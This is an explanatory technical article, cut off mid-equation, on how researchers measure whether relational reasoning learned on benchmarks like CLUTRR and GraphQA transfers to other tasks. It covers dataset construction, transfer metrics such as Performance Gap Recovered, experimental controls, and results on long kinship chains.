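# Out-of-distribution transfer of learned reasoning across relational benchmarks such as CLUTRR and GraphQA

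## CLUTRR, GraphQA and the kinds of shift between them

Relational reasoning means working out unstated relations from stated ones. If Ruth is Omar's sister and Omar is Lena's father, then Ruth is Lena's aunt. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well language models do this. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story about a family and names a family relation that the story leaves out. GraphQA consists of questions about graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. The model receives each graph as text.

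A model that scores high on either benchmark may have learned rules that it can use on other problems, or only regularities of that one set of questions. Because the score alone cannot distinguish the two, researchers train a model on one kind of relational problem and test it on another. The conclusions they can draw depend on exactly what they changed between training and testing.

### Training distributions and transfer

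Suppose a program writes family stories. It puts two or three stated relations into each story, takes the names from a fixed list and picks every answer equally often. The training distribution is everything the program could produce and the probability of each output. The training set is a finite sample from it.

In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from the program that generated its training data. These examples share the training data's statistical patterns, so if most training stories that mention a wedding have "wife" as the answer, most new ones will too. A model that relies on this pattern will keep scoring well. Such a pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts answers without the reasoning the task is meant to require.

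Transfer accuracy is a model's accuracy on a distribution or benchmark it did not train on. Researchers measure it in two main ways. In zero-shot transfer, they test the trained model on the new task with no further training or worked examples. In few-shot adaptation, they first train the model further on a small number of examples from the new task. High accuracy after few-shot adaptation is weaker evidence that the old skill carried over, because the model may have learned the new task from those examples.

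### How a CLUTRR story comes about

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is designed to test whether a model can both find the relations in a text and learn how relations combine. It starts from a small set of composition rules, each of which turns two linked relations into one. For example, a parent's parent is a grandparent, a sibling's parent is a parent, and a parent's sibling is an aunt or uncle. The published list has sixteen rules, all gender-neutral. A program then makes each story in four steps.

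1. It generates a random family, with marriages and parent–child links, and applies the rules over and over until the graph holds every relation that they can derive.
2. It picks one relation between two people in this graph. This is the target, the answer that the model will have to give.
3. It works backwards from the target, a procedure known as backward chaining. Each step replaces one relation with two relations from which a rule would derive it. The program stops when it has *k* facts.
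4. It turns the *k* facts into prose, using text that crowd workers wrote.

One of the published stories has three facts. Elvira goes shopping with her daughter Nancy. Pedro goes to the fair with his sister Allison. Pedro's mother, Nancy, is out with friends. The question is how Elvira is related to Allison.

The question is about Allison and Elvira, who are linked by a chain of three relations, or hops: Allison's sibling is Pedro, Pedro's parent is Nancy, and Nancy's parent is Elvira. Solving the question takes two rules.

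- Sibling, then parent, gives parent. So Nancy is Allison's parent.
- Parent, then parent, gives grandparent. So Elvira is Allison's grandparent, and since Elvira is female, the answer is "grandmother".

A solver could also join the last two hops first to find that Elvira is Pedro's grandparent, and then reach the same answer with a different rule, that a sibling's grandparent is a grandparent. Backward chaining runs such a derivation in reverse. It starts from "Elvira is Allison's grandparent", splits that into two parent links through Nancy, and then splits the link between Allison and Nancy into two links through Pedro.

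Paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the prose. Each received one, two or three facts and wrote a short story that contained them without revealing the answer. Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 of these texts, about 19 for each possible combination of facts, and had other workers check them. Three facts was the practical limit because the number of combinations grows too fast beyond that. For longer stories, the program joins short texts and swaps in new names from a list of 300, so a long CLUTRR story can read like several unrelated anecdotes about the same people. The program can also add facts that the solver does not need, such as a side branch of the family or a group of people with no link to the question.

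The model gets the two names instead of a written question and has to choose among 22 relations, so question phrasing cannot hint at the answer.

Sinha and colleagues made the test set differ from the training set by holding out 20% of the crowd-written texts and 10% of the possible combinations of three or more facts. They kept every combination of two facts in training, because holding one out would have hidden a rule altogether. The model therefore sees every rule in training, but some combinations of rules appear only in the test. Researchers call solving these new combinations systematic generalisation. The test stories can also be longer than any in training. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) describes a common version in which the model trains on 9,074 stories with two or three facts and is tested on 1,146 stories with two to ten.

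Sinha and colleagues tested people on the stories, using both crowd workers and trained annotators. The crowd workers got 85% right with two facts and 77% with three, but only 41% to 48% with four to six. The trained annotators, who had pen, paper and unlimited time, got everything right. The crowd workers' low scores seem to reflect effort more than ability, since they spent an average of 1 minute 23 seconds per puzzle when they were allowed up to 30 minutes, while the trained annotators took about six minutes.

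A perfect score on CLUTRR is not quite the right target for a model, though, because some of the benchmark's rules are conventions and some of its items are wrong. One convention makes the uncle of a man's son that man's brother, when in a real family he could equally be a brother-in-law. A model that reasons carefully about real families would lose marks here, and learning the convention is of no use outside CLUTRR. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports 16 wrong items among 400 from version 1.3 of the data. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found nine short stories for which the benchmark's own rules give two different answers. These flaws are too few to explain the remaining gap, since the best frontier reasoning model in Mohsenvand's comparison scored 73.2% from the text of the stories.

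### How a GraphQA question comes about

In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) built GraphQA to find out how best to present a graph to a language model in writing. Each item has a graph, a text version of it and a question.

The graphs are random and have 5 to 20 nodes. Most of the main experiments use Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same, independent probability of being linked. Other generators produce graphs with a few heavily linked nodes, graphs with separate communities, and simple shapes such as a star, a path or a complete graph (one with every possible link). Standard graph software computes the correct answers.

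The way a graph is given to a language model is its graph encoding. Take a graph with five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, and five edges. The adjacency encoding is a list of pairs:

(0, 1) (0, 2) (1, 2) (2, 3) (3, 4)

The incident encoding has one line per node, such as "Node 2 is connected to nodes 0, 1, 3." The friendship encoding replaces the numbers with first names, so the edge between nodes 2 and 3 becomes "John and Michael are friends." Fatemi and colleagues compared nine encodings of the same underlying graph, including ones that use the names of politicians and *Game of Thrones* characters.

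The six tasks in their main experiments are edge existence (are these two nodes linked?), node degree (how many links does this node have?), node count, edge count, connected nodes (which nodes are linked to this one?) and cycle check (can one leave a node and return to it without using an edge twice?). Three of them go as follows on the five-node graph above.

- Node degree: node 3 appears in two pairs, (2, 3) and (3, 4), so its degree is 2.
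- Connected nodes: the neighbours of node 2 are 0, 1 and 3.
- Cycle check: yes, because 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads back to 0. Without the edge (0, 1) the answer would be no.

Fatemi and colleagues put these questions to PaLM 62B, a Google language model that is now several generations old. Its scores are outdated as a measure of ability, but they still reveal a good deal about the test.

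On the connected-nodes task, PaLM 62B scored 19.8% with the adjacency encoding, 53.8% with the incident encoding and 4.0% with the friendship encoding. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the incident encoding helps because it puts the relevant facts close together. In the small example, the incident text lists the neighbours of node 2 on one line, while the adjacency encoding spreads them over three pairs, with node 2 second in two of them. On edge existence, however, the incident encoding did worse than the adjacency encoding, 39.6% against 45.8%. Changing only the encoding from adjacency to incident therefore raised the score by 34 points on one task and lowered it by 6 on another. If an experiment changes both the encoding and the task, its results can't show which one caused a drop.

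All of these scores come from what Fatemi and colleagues call zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt describes the task but includes no solved examples. This is not zero-shot transfer, because PaLM was not first trained on a source task. Their "few-shot" condition adds solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights, whereas few-shot adaptation updates the weights.

The cycle check shows how a skewed set of answers can inflate a model's score. About 82% of the graphs in this experiment contain a cycle, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 82%. PaLM 62B averaged 76.0% over the nine encodings, which is lower. When Fatemi and colleagues split the results by type of graph, PaLM got 91.7% on complete graphs, which always have cycles here, and 5.9% on paths, which never do. Always answering "yes" would give similar results, 100% and 0%. PaLM had not been trained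 on these graphs, so it did not learn this shortcut from GraphQA, but training on them would reward it.

A seventh task, disconnected nodes, reverses the connected-nodes question by asking the model to list the nodes that a given node has no link to. PaLM 62B scored 0.5%. The text names every node and edge, so it contains all the facts needed, but the model has to subtract the node's neighbours from the full set of nodes. PaLM was already weak at listing neighbours (14.7% on average), so the result doesn't clearly show that one skill failed to transfer to the other. It does suggest that a small change to a question can alter the task substantially.

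### The other GraphQA

A second benchmark has the same name. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, also called theirs GraphQA, and it has almost nothing in common with the first except that both pair graphs with questions. He and colleagues took three existing datasets and converted them to one format:

- ExplaGraphs has 2,766 tiny graphs of commonsense concepts, about five nodes each. The task is to decide whether one argument supports or contradicts another.
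- SceneGraphs has 100,000 graphs that describe the objects in an image and how they stand to each other.
- WebQSP has 4,737 questions about facts in Freebase, a large database of general knowledge. Its graphs average 1,371 nodes.

The nodes and edges in this benchmark carry text, and the answer is often a word attached to a node. He and colleagues contrast their benchmark with work on basic tasks such as node degree and edge existence, that is, with the first GraphQA.

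Later papers use the name GraphQA for either benchmark, which causes confusion. *GRAG* (2024) uses it for the one from He and colleagues, while the survey of benchmarks in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the one with seven classical tasks on graphs of 5 to 20 nodes. A claim that a method "transfers to GraphQA" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which benchmark is meant. From here on, "GraphQA" refers to the benchmark from Fatemi and colleagues.

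### What CLUTRR and GraphQA have in common

CLUTRR and GraphQA both use small, program-generated graphs and give them to the model as text, but they have little else in common.

| | CLUTRR | GraphQA |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Labelled: mother, brother, husband | Plain: a link exists or it does not |
| Work for the solver | Find the chain between two people and compose its relations | Look up, count, list or search |
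| Knowledge needed | Composition rules for kinship | Definitions of terms such as "degree" and "cycle" |
| Text | Crowd-written prose | A list of edges, or one repeated sentence pattern |
| Size | Usually 2 to 10 facts | 5 to 20 nodes, up to 190 edges |
| Answer | One of 22 relation words | Yes or no, a number, or a list of nodes |

The deepest difference between the two benchmarks is whether answers depend on edge labels. Changing "mother" to "sister" in a CLUTRR story usually changes the answer. In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues gave every edge of a GraphQA graph a random label, such as colleague, spouse, sibling or neighbour. No correct answer changed, because none of the questions depend on the type of link. A model trained only on GraphQA could therefore learn to ignore labels, which would make it fail on CLUTRR.

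The skill that could plausibly transfer between CLUTRR and GraphQA is following links through a text, which means finding every mention of a node, moving to its neighbour and keeping track of the nodes already visited. This skill is needed to find the chain in a CLUTRR problem and the loop in a GraphQA cycle check. CLUTRR's composition rules could not transfer, because GraphQA's questions don't involve them. A model might also learn a more general habit from either benchmark, such as writing out intermediate steps before answering. Most of GraphQA's questions would be poor places to look for transfer; counting nodes, for example, doesn't require following a chain.

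Researchers can also remove some of the differences. CLUTRR has a symbolic form that gives the relations directly, without a story. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) used both forms and found that rules a model had written down from symbolic examples also helped GPT-4 on the prose version. Only the text changes between the two forms, so the result is much easier to interpret than transfer from one benchmark to another.

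### A ladder of shifts

The comparison suggests an order for the experiments, by how much of the training material is still usable at test time.

1. Wording. The facts and the rules are the same, and the sentences are new. Crowd-written texts that Sinha and colleagues held out of training are a case of this, and so is a switch from the adjacency to the friendship encoding.

2. Size or chain length. The model trains on stories with three facts and meets stories with ten, or trains on small graphs and meets larger ones. The rules do not change but the combinations multiply. For the first version of CLUTRR, Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, counted the distinct chains in a family of three generations with three children per parent: 40 with three hops, 610 with five and 5,628 with seven. A model that has memorised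 chains is lost at seven hops. One that applies rules pair by pair has everything it needs, provided it does not slip along the way.

3. Rules. The relations themselves are new, and so are the ways in which they combine. What a model knows about grandmothers is now worthless, and only the procedure of joining relations two at a time can survive. CLUTRR on its own never gets this far. As the project's introduction for general readers, McGill University's *Introducing CLUTRR*, explains, the test stories come from the same knowledge base as the training stories.

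4. Task. The input is of the same kind and the question is different, as when a model trains on finding shortest paths and has to decide whether two nodes are connected at all.

5. Benchmark. Text, rules, task and form of answer all change at once. Going from CLUTRR to GraphQA belongs here, as does going from graph problems to everyday questions or to mathematics.

NLGift, a test suite for models fine-tuned on graph problems, uses a similar classification, with five kinds of shift: semantic, numerical, structural, reasoning and real-world. Semantic shift roughly matches a change of wording, while reasoning and real-world shifts belong near the top of the ladder.

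The rungs are ordered by how much is left to transfer, not by how hard each step is, and even a low rung can greatly reduce accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues let training and test stories share the same crowd-written texts, the models that read prose came close to a model that received the family graph directly. Much of their difficulty had therefore come from unfamiliar sentences. On the top rung, it is fair to ask whether transfer should be expected at all. The McGill introduction notes that nobody would expect a model trained on English sentences to cope with Bengali. A failure on the top rung may only mean that the two benchmarks have little in common, whereas a failure on the second rung counts against the model, because it had seen every rule it needed.

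Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that runs the most direct experiment, training a model on CLUTRR and testing it on GraphQA, or the reverse. The evidence comes from experiments that change some features of the task and keep others. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening* (2025), for example, trains models on reasoning questions about subway maps and tests them on reasoning questions about computer networks. A model built on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 36.1%, and one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 26.1%. Whether 36.1% is a success depends on what the same model would have scored without training on subway maps.

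## How transfer is measured

Researchers judge a transfer score, such as the 36.1% on computer networks, by comparing it with other scores. Each measure of transfer uses a different comparison.

Most measures of transfer need only four scores. In *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, the paper that introduced NLGift, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on 500 shortest-path problems, which ask for the route between two nodes with the lowest total edge weight. Among other tests, they gave it 500 connectivity problems, which ask only whether a route exists.

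| Score | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, in-distribution accuracy | Shortest path | Shortest path | 38.0% |
| *t*, transfer accuracy | Shortest path | Connectivity | 65.6% |
| *u*, untrained baseline | Neither task | Connectivity | 52.0% |
| *d*, accuracy after direct training | Connectivity | Connectivity | 72.8% |

### Accuracy, gain and gap

Raw transfer accuracy is *t* alone, here 65.6%. It combines what the model learned from the source task, what it could already do before that training, and what it would get right by guessing. If the answers are balanced, guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so 65.6% is much less impressive here than it would be on CLUTRR, which has about twenty possible answers.

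The gain over the untrained baseline is *t* − *u*, or 13.6 points. Subtracting *u* removes the model's earlier ability, as long as *u* measures that ability properly. Some papers divide the gain by the baseline, which makes small gains look large when the baseline is low. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to sort the nodes of small graphs and tested it on large ones, where its accuracy went from 0 to 2.2%, an infinite relative gain.

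The gap between in-distribution and transfer accuracy is *s* − *t*. In this example it is −27.6 points because connectivity, the task the model had not trained on, is easier. The gap therefore reflects both failed transfer and any difference in difficulty between the tasks. It also depends on in-distribution accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that one model lost 44.2 points on unfamiliar grid sizes after training on small grids, but 13.6 after training on large ones. A model that scores 20% in distribution can lose at most 20 points, however badly it transfers, and a model that has learned nothing may show no gap.

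### Performance Gap Recovered

Performance Gap Recovered (PGR) is the gain from training on the source task divided by the gain from training on the test task itself:

PGR = (*t* − *u*) / (*d* − *u*)

Burns and colleagues devised this fraction in 2023 for a different problem, training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, they used the weak model's score as the floor and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers as the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues replaced these with the untrained baseline and direct training. For the example above,

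PGR = (65.6 − 52.0) / (72.8 − 52.0) = 13.6 / 20.8 = 0.65.

Training on shortest paths gave the model about two thirds of the gain that training on connectivity would have given it. A PGR of 0 means no gain, and 1 means source training helped as much as direct training. If direct training lowers the score, PGR is meaningless, because a loss from source training divided by a loss from direct training gives a positive number. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in the corresponding case, where the floor is above the ceiling.

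Zhang and colleagues set two standards. "Significant transfer" requires a gain that passes a statistical test at *p* < 0.01. With *n* questions and *p̄* as the average of the two accuracies, the test statistic is

*z* = (*t* − *u*) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*) = 0.136 / √(2 × 0.588 × 0.412 / 500) ≈ 4.4,

well above the required 2.58. "Strong recovery" requires a PGR of at least 0.8, which this result misses. The model got 328 questions right and needed 344. The miss is less certain than the gain, however. If the three scores are treated as independent samples of 500 questions, the 95% range for PGR runs from about 0.4 to 0.9.

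PGR becomes misleading when direct training achieves little. One example is maximum flow, the task of finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Llama-2-7B was trained on problems with small whole-number capacities and tested on problems with decimal ones. It scored 6.0%, compared with 2.8% untrained and 5.2% after direct training.

PGR = (6.0 − 2.8) / (5.2 − 2.8) = 3.2 / 2.4 = 1.33

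This apparently better-than-perfect transfer rests on a small number of correct answers. The three scores are 30, 14 and 26 correct out of 500, so PGR is (30 − 14)/(26 − 14), or 16/12. If direct training had produced eight more correct answers, PGR would have been 0.8. The gain also fails the test for significant transfer (*z* ≈ 2.5), and Zhang and colleagues flag the result for that reason.

Averaging PGRs makes this worse. The mean of 0.65 and 1.33 is 0.99, which suggests nearly full recovery, but summing the gains before dividing gives 16.8 / 23.2 = 0.72. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) sums before dividing in a similar measure so that a near-zero gain can't dominate the result. Zhang and colleagues averaged PGRs when they compared training methods across graph sizes. The method with the highest average PGR, 1.68, had a mean accuracy of 4.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning had an average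 PGR of 0.89 and a mean accuracy of 48.9%.

A PGR above 1 can reflect a real advantage from training on a different distribution. For example, Llama-2-7B found shortest paths in small graphs 10.8% of the time at baseline, 65.6% after training on small graphs, and 75.6% after training on large graphs. Papers should report the three scores used to calculate a PGR so that readers can tell whether a value above 1 reflects such an advantage.

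### The transferability index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, needed a measure for models trained on mathematics and tested on many other things. For each benchmark they take the relative gain, (after − before) / before, and average it within a group of benchmarks. The transferability index is then

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

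PGR divides the model's gain on the test task by the gain that direct training on that task would have produced. TI instead divides by the model's gain in the subject it was trained on, so a model trained on mathematics can get a high TI because it barely improved at mathematics.

One of their models, trained on written solutions from a larger model, has a TI of 741.5 on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Its relative gains on the four benchmarks in that group were +14%, −21%, −7% and +548%. The last is from ACPBench, a set of planning problems, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The average gain is 133.5%, and dividing it by the average gain of 18.0% on mathematics gives 7.415. Without ACPBench the index would be about −25, so its sign depends on that one benchmark. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, has an index of only 79.6, although it beat the first on three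 of the four benchmarks.

*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) adapts the index to languages and warns that this version measures relative efficiency, not ability. It makes sense to read the original index the same way.

### Adaptation curves and the scratch control

A model may fail a new task at first only because it hasn't learned what kind of answer to give. Researchers therefore also use few-shot adaptation and plot accuracy against the number of examples. Accuracy nearly always rises with more examples, even without transfer, so the curve must be compared with that of a scratch control, which is the same model given the same examples but no source training. Transfer is the distance between the two curves.

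In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four graph tasks and then gave it 30 examples of each new task. It reached 96.6% on edge existence, but a control trained from scratch reached 96.8%, so the score is not evidence of transfer. The earlier training did help on a cycle question, where the model reached 99.4% and the control only 78.0%.

The distance can also be read sideways, in examples saved. Suppose a source-trained model reaches 80% after 30 examples and the control needs 200. The source training was then worth 170 examples. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, call this quantity the effective data transferred. They trained models on English text, then on Python code, and fitted

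*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> × *N*<sup>β</sup>,

where *D*<sub>T</sub> is the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python the model trained on, *N* is the model's size, and *k*, α and β are fitted constants. For English to Python α was 0.18, so ten times as much Python raised the transferred amount only about 1.5 times. The benefit is greatest, relative to the new data, when new data are scarce. With plenty of Python, the smallest models did worse after English training than without it. Curves can cross, in other words, and a single point at 30 examples may not predict the order at 500.

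Training "from scratch" can mean two things. Hernandez and colleagues trained their controls from random weights, but in most work on relational benchmarks, the control is a pretrained language model that skipped only the training on the source task.

### Controls that separate reasoning from other causes

Even a clear gain over the right baseline may have nothing to do with relational reasoning. The simplest alternative explanation is that the training and test sets happen to have similar answer frequencies. A model trained on GraphQA's cycle checks, where most answers are "yes", could gain on any new test with the same imbalance. Shirai and colleagues therefore capped any one answer's share at 50% for yes-or-no tasks and 5% for edge counts. Where a test can't be rebalanced, researchers can report the score from always giving the most common answer.

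A low score doesn't always show that reasoning failed to transfer, because models can also lose points over answer format. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether there was a path from A to E, and it gave only the edge from A to E. The expected answer was "yes", so the scoring program marked the response wrong. On the cycle question, Shirai and colleagues' models scored below chance before they saw any examples, largely because they searched the graph correctly but continued past the starting node without answering.

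Answer format can also inflate measured gains. Lyu tested models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a program rewards correct answers. The scoring programs mostly looked for a boxed answer. The original models tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often boxed the letter. On four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual scoring programs and 4.0 points with one that accepted both forms. By this measure, the change in format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, the share was about 2%, so the effect has to be measured for each model.

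One remedy is to restrict the permitted answers, as *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) does for CLUTRR with a list of 21 relation words. A more drastic one is to familiarise every model with the test first. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained each model on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Specially trained mathematics models had led by an average of 27 points, and this lead almost disappeared. This suggests that untrained baselines are often too low. It doesn't prove that familiarity accounted for all 27 points, since practice on the test questions may also teach some mathematics.

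A test of whether a skill carries over to a new task needs to keep the wording the same. *G1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on graph problems, notes that its move to other graph benchmarks changes the graphs, the tasks and the encoding together. Success on those benchmarks is good evidence of broad transfer, but any of the three changes could explain a failure.

Overlap with pretraining data is harder to exclude, because the companies that train the largest models rarely publish their data. Zhang and colleagues counted how often keywords from four graph encodings appear in Dolma, a public text collection, and found that ChatGPT generally did better with encodings whose keywords were more common. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four encodings and uses Dolma as a substitute for the real training data. Newly generated questions prevent a model from recalling the answers,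 but the model may still be more familiar with some kinds of text than others.

Finally, one training run is not enough to measure transfer, because results can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An average can hide such a spread. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the runs of the two best models fell into a good group and a bad group, although only the batching of the training data differed.

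The *z*-test above accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error usually quoted. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates from its own reinforcement-learning runs that a comparison needs about 16 seeds per side to establish a 5-point gain and 99 to establish a 2-point gain. Small test sets add further noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's score could vary by 5 to 15 points between evaluation runs, with the largest variation on tests of 30 and 40 questions.

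### Transfer of weights and transfer of an architecture

A trained model consists of an architecture, the fixed design of the network, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a paper reports that a method "works on" several benchmarks, it may mean that the same trained weights did well on all of them, or that researchers retrained the same architecture for each. Success after retraining shows that the architecture suits several kinds of problem, but only success with the same weights can show that learned reasoning carried over.

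Mohsenvand reports results for a network on CLRS-30, a set of thirty classical algorithm tasks. The architecture averaged 97.04% when trained separately for each task and 97.20% when one set of weights was trained on all thirty. The tasks can therefore share weights without lowering average accuracy, but neither figure measures transfer, because both come from tasks the network had trained on.

*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) trains a network on one graph of facts and tests it on others without further training. Replacing the training graph with one from Wikidata, a public database, didn't help even on other Wikidata graphs, where the score fell by 0.003. A close match between training and test data therefore doesn't explain the transfer. Models trained on the logic puzzles in *SLR* (2025) gained an average of 6.6 points on CLUTRR. Calculating a PGR would also require the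 models' scores after training on CLUTRR itself.

### A test between CLUTRR and GraphQA

These measures and controls are enough to design the missing experiment. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained language model on CLUTRR and another on GraphQA, with balanced answers, then test both copies and the original model on both benchmarks. These scores would give a PGR in each direction.

The next step is to rewrite each benchmark in the other's format. The CLUTRR story about Allison and Elvira becomes the list of labelled edges (0, 1, brother), (1, 2, mother), (2, 3, mother). A GraphQA graph becomes a story in which each edge is a sentence about two friends. Testing the version trained on CLUTRR stories on both benchmarks in both formats then separates the effect of changing the wording from the effect of changing the task.

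| Test | Change from training |
|---|---|
| CLUTRR as stories | None |
| CLUTRR as edge lists | Wording |
| GraphQA as stories | Task |
| GraphQA as edge lists | Wording and task |

The version trained on GraphQA gets the same four tests, with the changes reversed. Each version then adapts to the other benchmark with 0, 30 or 500 examples and is compared with a control trained from scratch on the same examples. At 0 examples, the control is the untrained baseline.

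Cycle check is the main test among the GraphQA tasks. Node count guards against false positives because it doesn't require following links. Every score should include the share of responses that contained no readable answer. If runs vary as much as in *What Broke & Why*, about four seeds on each side of a comparison would be enough to establish a 10-point difference.

For the version trained on CLUTRR, the main possible results would mean the following.

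| Result on GraphQA | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Cycle check improves at 0 examples in both formats; node count does not | Following links carried over |
| Cycle check improves only in story form | The skill carried over but depends on familiar wording |
| Cycle check and node count improve equally | The model learned how to answer questions of this kind |
| No gain at 0 examples, a lead over the control at 30, none at 500 | Source training made the new task quicker to learn |
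| No lead over the control at any point | CLUTRR taught nothing that GraphQA can use, or the effect is smaller than the noise |
| Behind the control at 500 examples | Source training got in the way |

Failure on GraphQA edge lists would be weak evidence of poor reasoning if the same model also failed on CLUTRR edge lists, because it would be unable to use that format even for the task it was trained on. Transfer might also occur in only one direction. CLUTRR requires a model to use edge labels and GraphQA does not, so training on CLUTRR could improve results on GraphQA even if training on GraphQA did not improve results on CLUTRR.

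## From short family chains to long ones in CLUTRR

A model can solve a ten-hop story in CLUTRR with nine applications of the rules it needs for shorter stories, so long chains test whether it has learned those rules. Researchers have run this test since 2019, usually by training on chains of 2 to 3 or 2 to 4 hops and testing on chains of up to 10.

### Results from 2019 and 2020

Sinha and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 stories per chain length, tested it on 100 per length, and repeated the experiment ten times with new stories. Most of the models, including BERT and MAC (a network designed for multi-step questions), read the stories as text. A graph attention network, which computes each person's representation partly from those of the people linked to them, received the family graph instead.

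With chains of two and three hops in both training and testing, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | Family graph | 100% |
| BERT with an added sequence-reading network | Story | 67% |
| MAC | Story | 63% |
| BERT | Story | 37% |

Beyond those lengths, every model lost accuracy as the chains grew, and the text models generalised much worse than the graph network. Adding four-hop stories to the training set helped all the models, especially the graph network. BERT's 37% understates what it could have learned, because Sinha and colleagues left its weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top.

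The graph network had learned less about kinship than its 100% score suggests. In another test, Sinha and colleagues added true but unnecessary facts that created a second route between people on the chain. The original chain was still there, so a solver applying the rules would have scored just as well. The network, trained only on plain chains, fell to 24%, while MAC scored 71%. When the network's training included second routes, it scored 98%.

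In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), Gontier, Sinha and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a proof before answering. With the benchmark's 272 names, about 1.5 million facts of the form "Anna is Bob's mother" are possible, and the models failed on facts that were new to them. Gontier and colleagues then cut the names to 20 so that the training set covered every fact, but it still contained only about half of the individual proof steps in the longer test problems.

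These models trained on chains of two, four and six relations. On stories made of simple template sentences, the models for all but one style of proof also reached roughly 80% accuracy or more at the untrained lengths of three and five. Accuracy dropped sharply past six relations. On the longest chains, most of the proof-writing models scored below 10%, about as good as always naming the most common relation. Models that answered without a proof did better. On crowd-written prose, accuracy fell steadily with chain length even within the trained range.

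One check by Gontier and colleagues suggests that some of this failure was unrelated to kinship. They gave the models the correct proof, which contains the answer, and asked only for the answer. Accuracy still fell on long chains, to zero in one set-up. They attribute this to the models having learned the answer's position in the text, which changes in longer proofs.

### Joining relations two at a time

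These architectures do not force a network to break a ten-hop chain into nine small problems. Two later designs build in this decomposition. Both take the family graph as input, so neither has to read a story.

*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conditional Theorem Provers, which work backwards from a possible answer. In the earlier story, Allison's brother is Pedro, Pedro's mother is Nancy and Nancy's mother is Elvira. A prover scores the claim that Elvira is Allison's grandparent in these steps.

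1. A trained module takes the relation in the claim, "grandparent", and produces a rule for it, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". This splits the claim in two: some person is Allison's parent, and Elvira is that person's parent.
2. The prover looks for matching facts in the graph. It represents relations as lists of numbers, so a match has a strength between 0 and 1.
3. The fact that Elvira is Nancy's mother matches the second half. No stated fact makes Nancy Allison's parent, so that half goes back to step 1 and splits again, through Pedro.
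4. A proof is as strong as its weakest match, and the claim takes the strength of its best proof.

The module in step 1 depends only on the relation, not on the length of the chain. A longer story requires more calls to the same module, but there is no new kind of problem to learn. The rules are also readable after training and include "a child's child is a grandchild" and "a spouse's child is a child".

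After training on two and three hops, most of the networks that Minervini and colleagues compared with their provers could handle four or five hops, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer chains. The provers stayed significantly more accurate. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads facts one at a time and keeps a running summary, came surprisingly close, perhaps because updating the summary also combines the links of a chain one at a time. Minervini and colleagues tuned every model twice, once on three-hop graphs and once on nine-hop graphs. The three-hop version is the cleaner test, because in the other the long chains had already influenced the choice of settings.

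The Edge Transformer works forwards. In an ordinary transformer each person would have one representation, which would have to record both the relations that person has and who they are with. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, suspected that this double duty hinders generalisation. They gave every ordered pair of people a representation of its own, and the network updates each pair through every possible third person:

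*a*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>l</sub> α<sub>ilj</sub> (*V*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>il</sub> ⊙ *V*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>lj</sub>)

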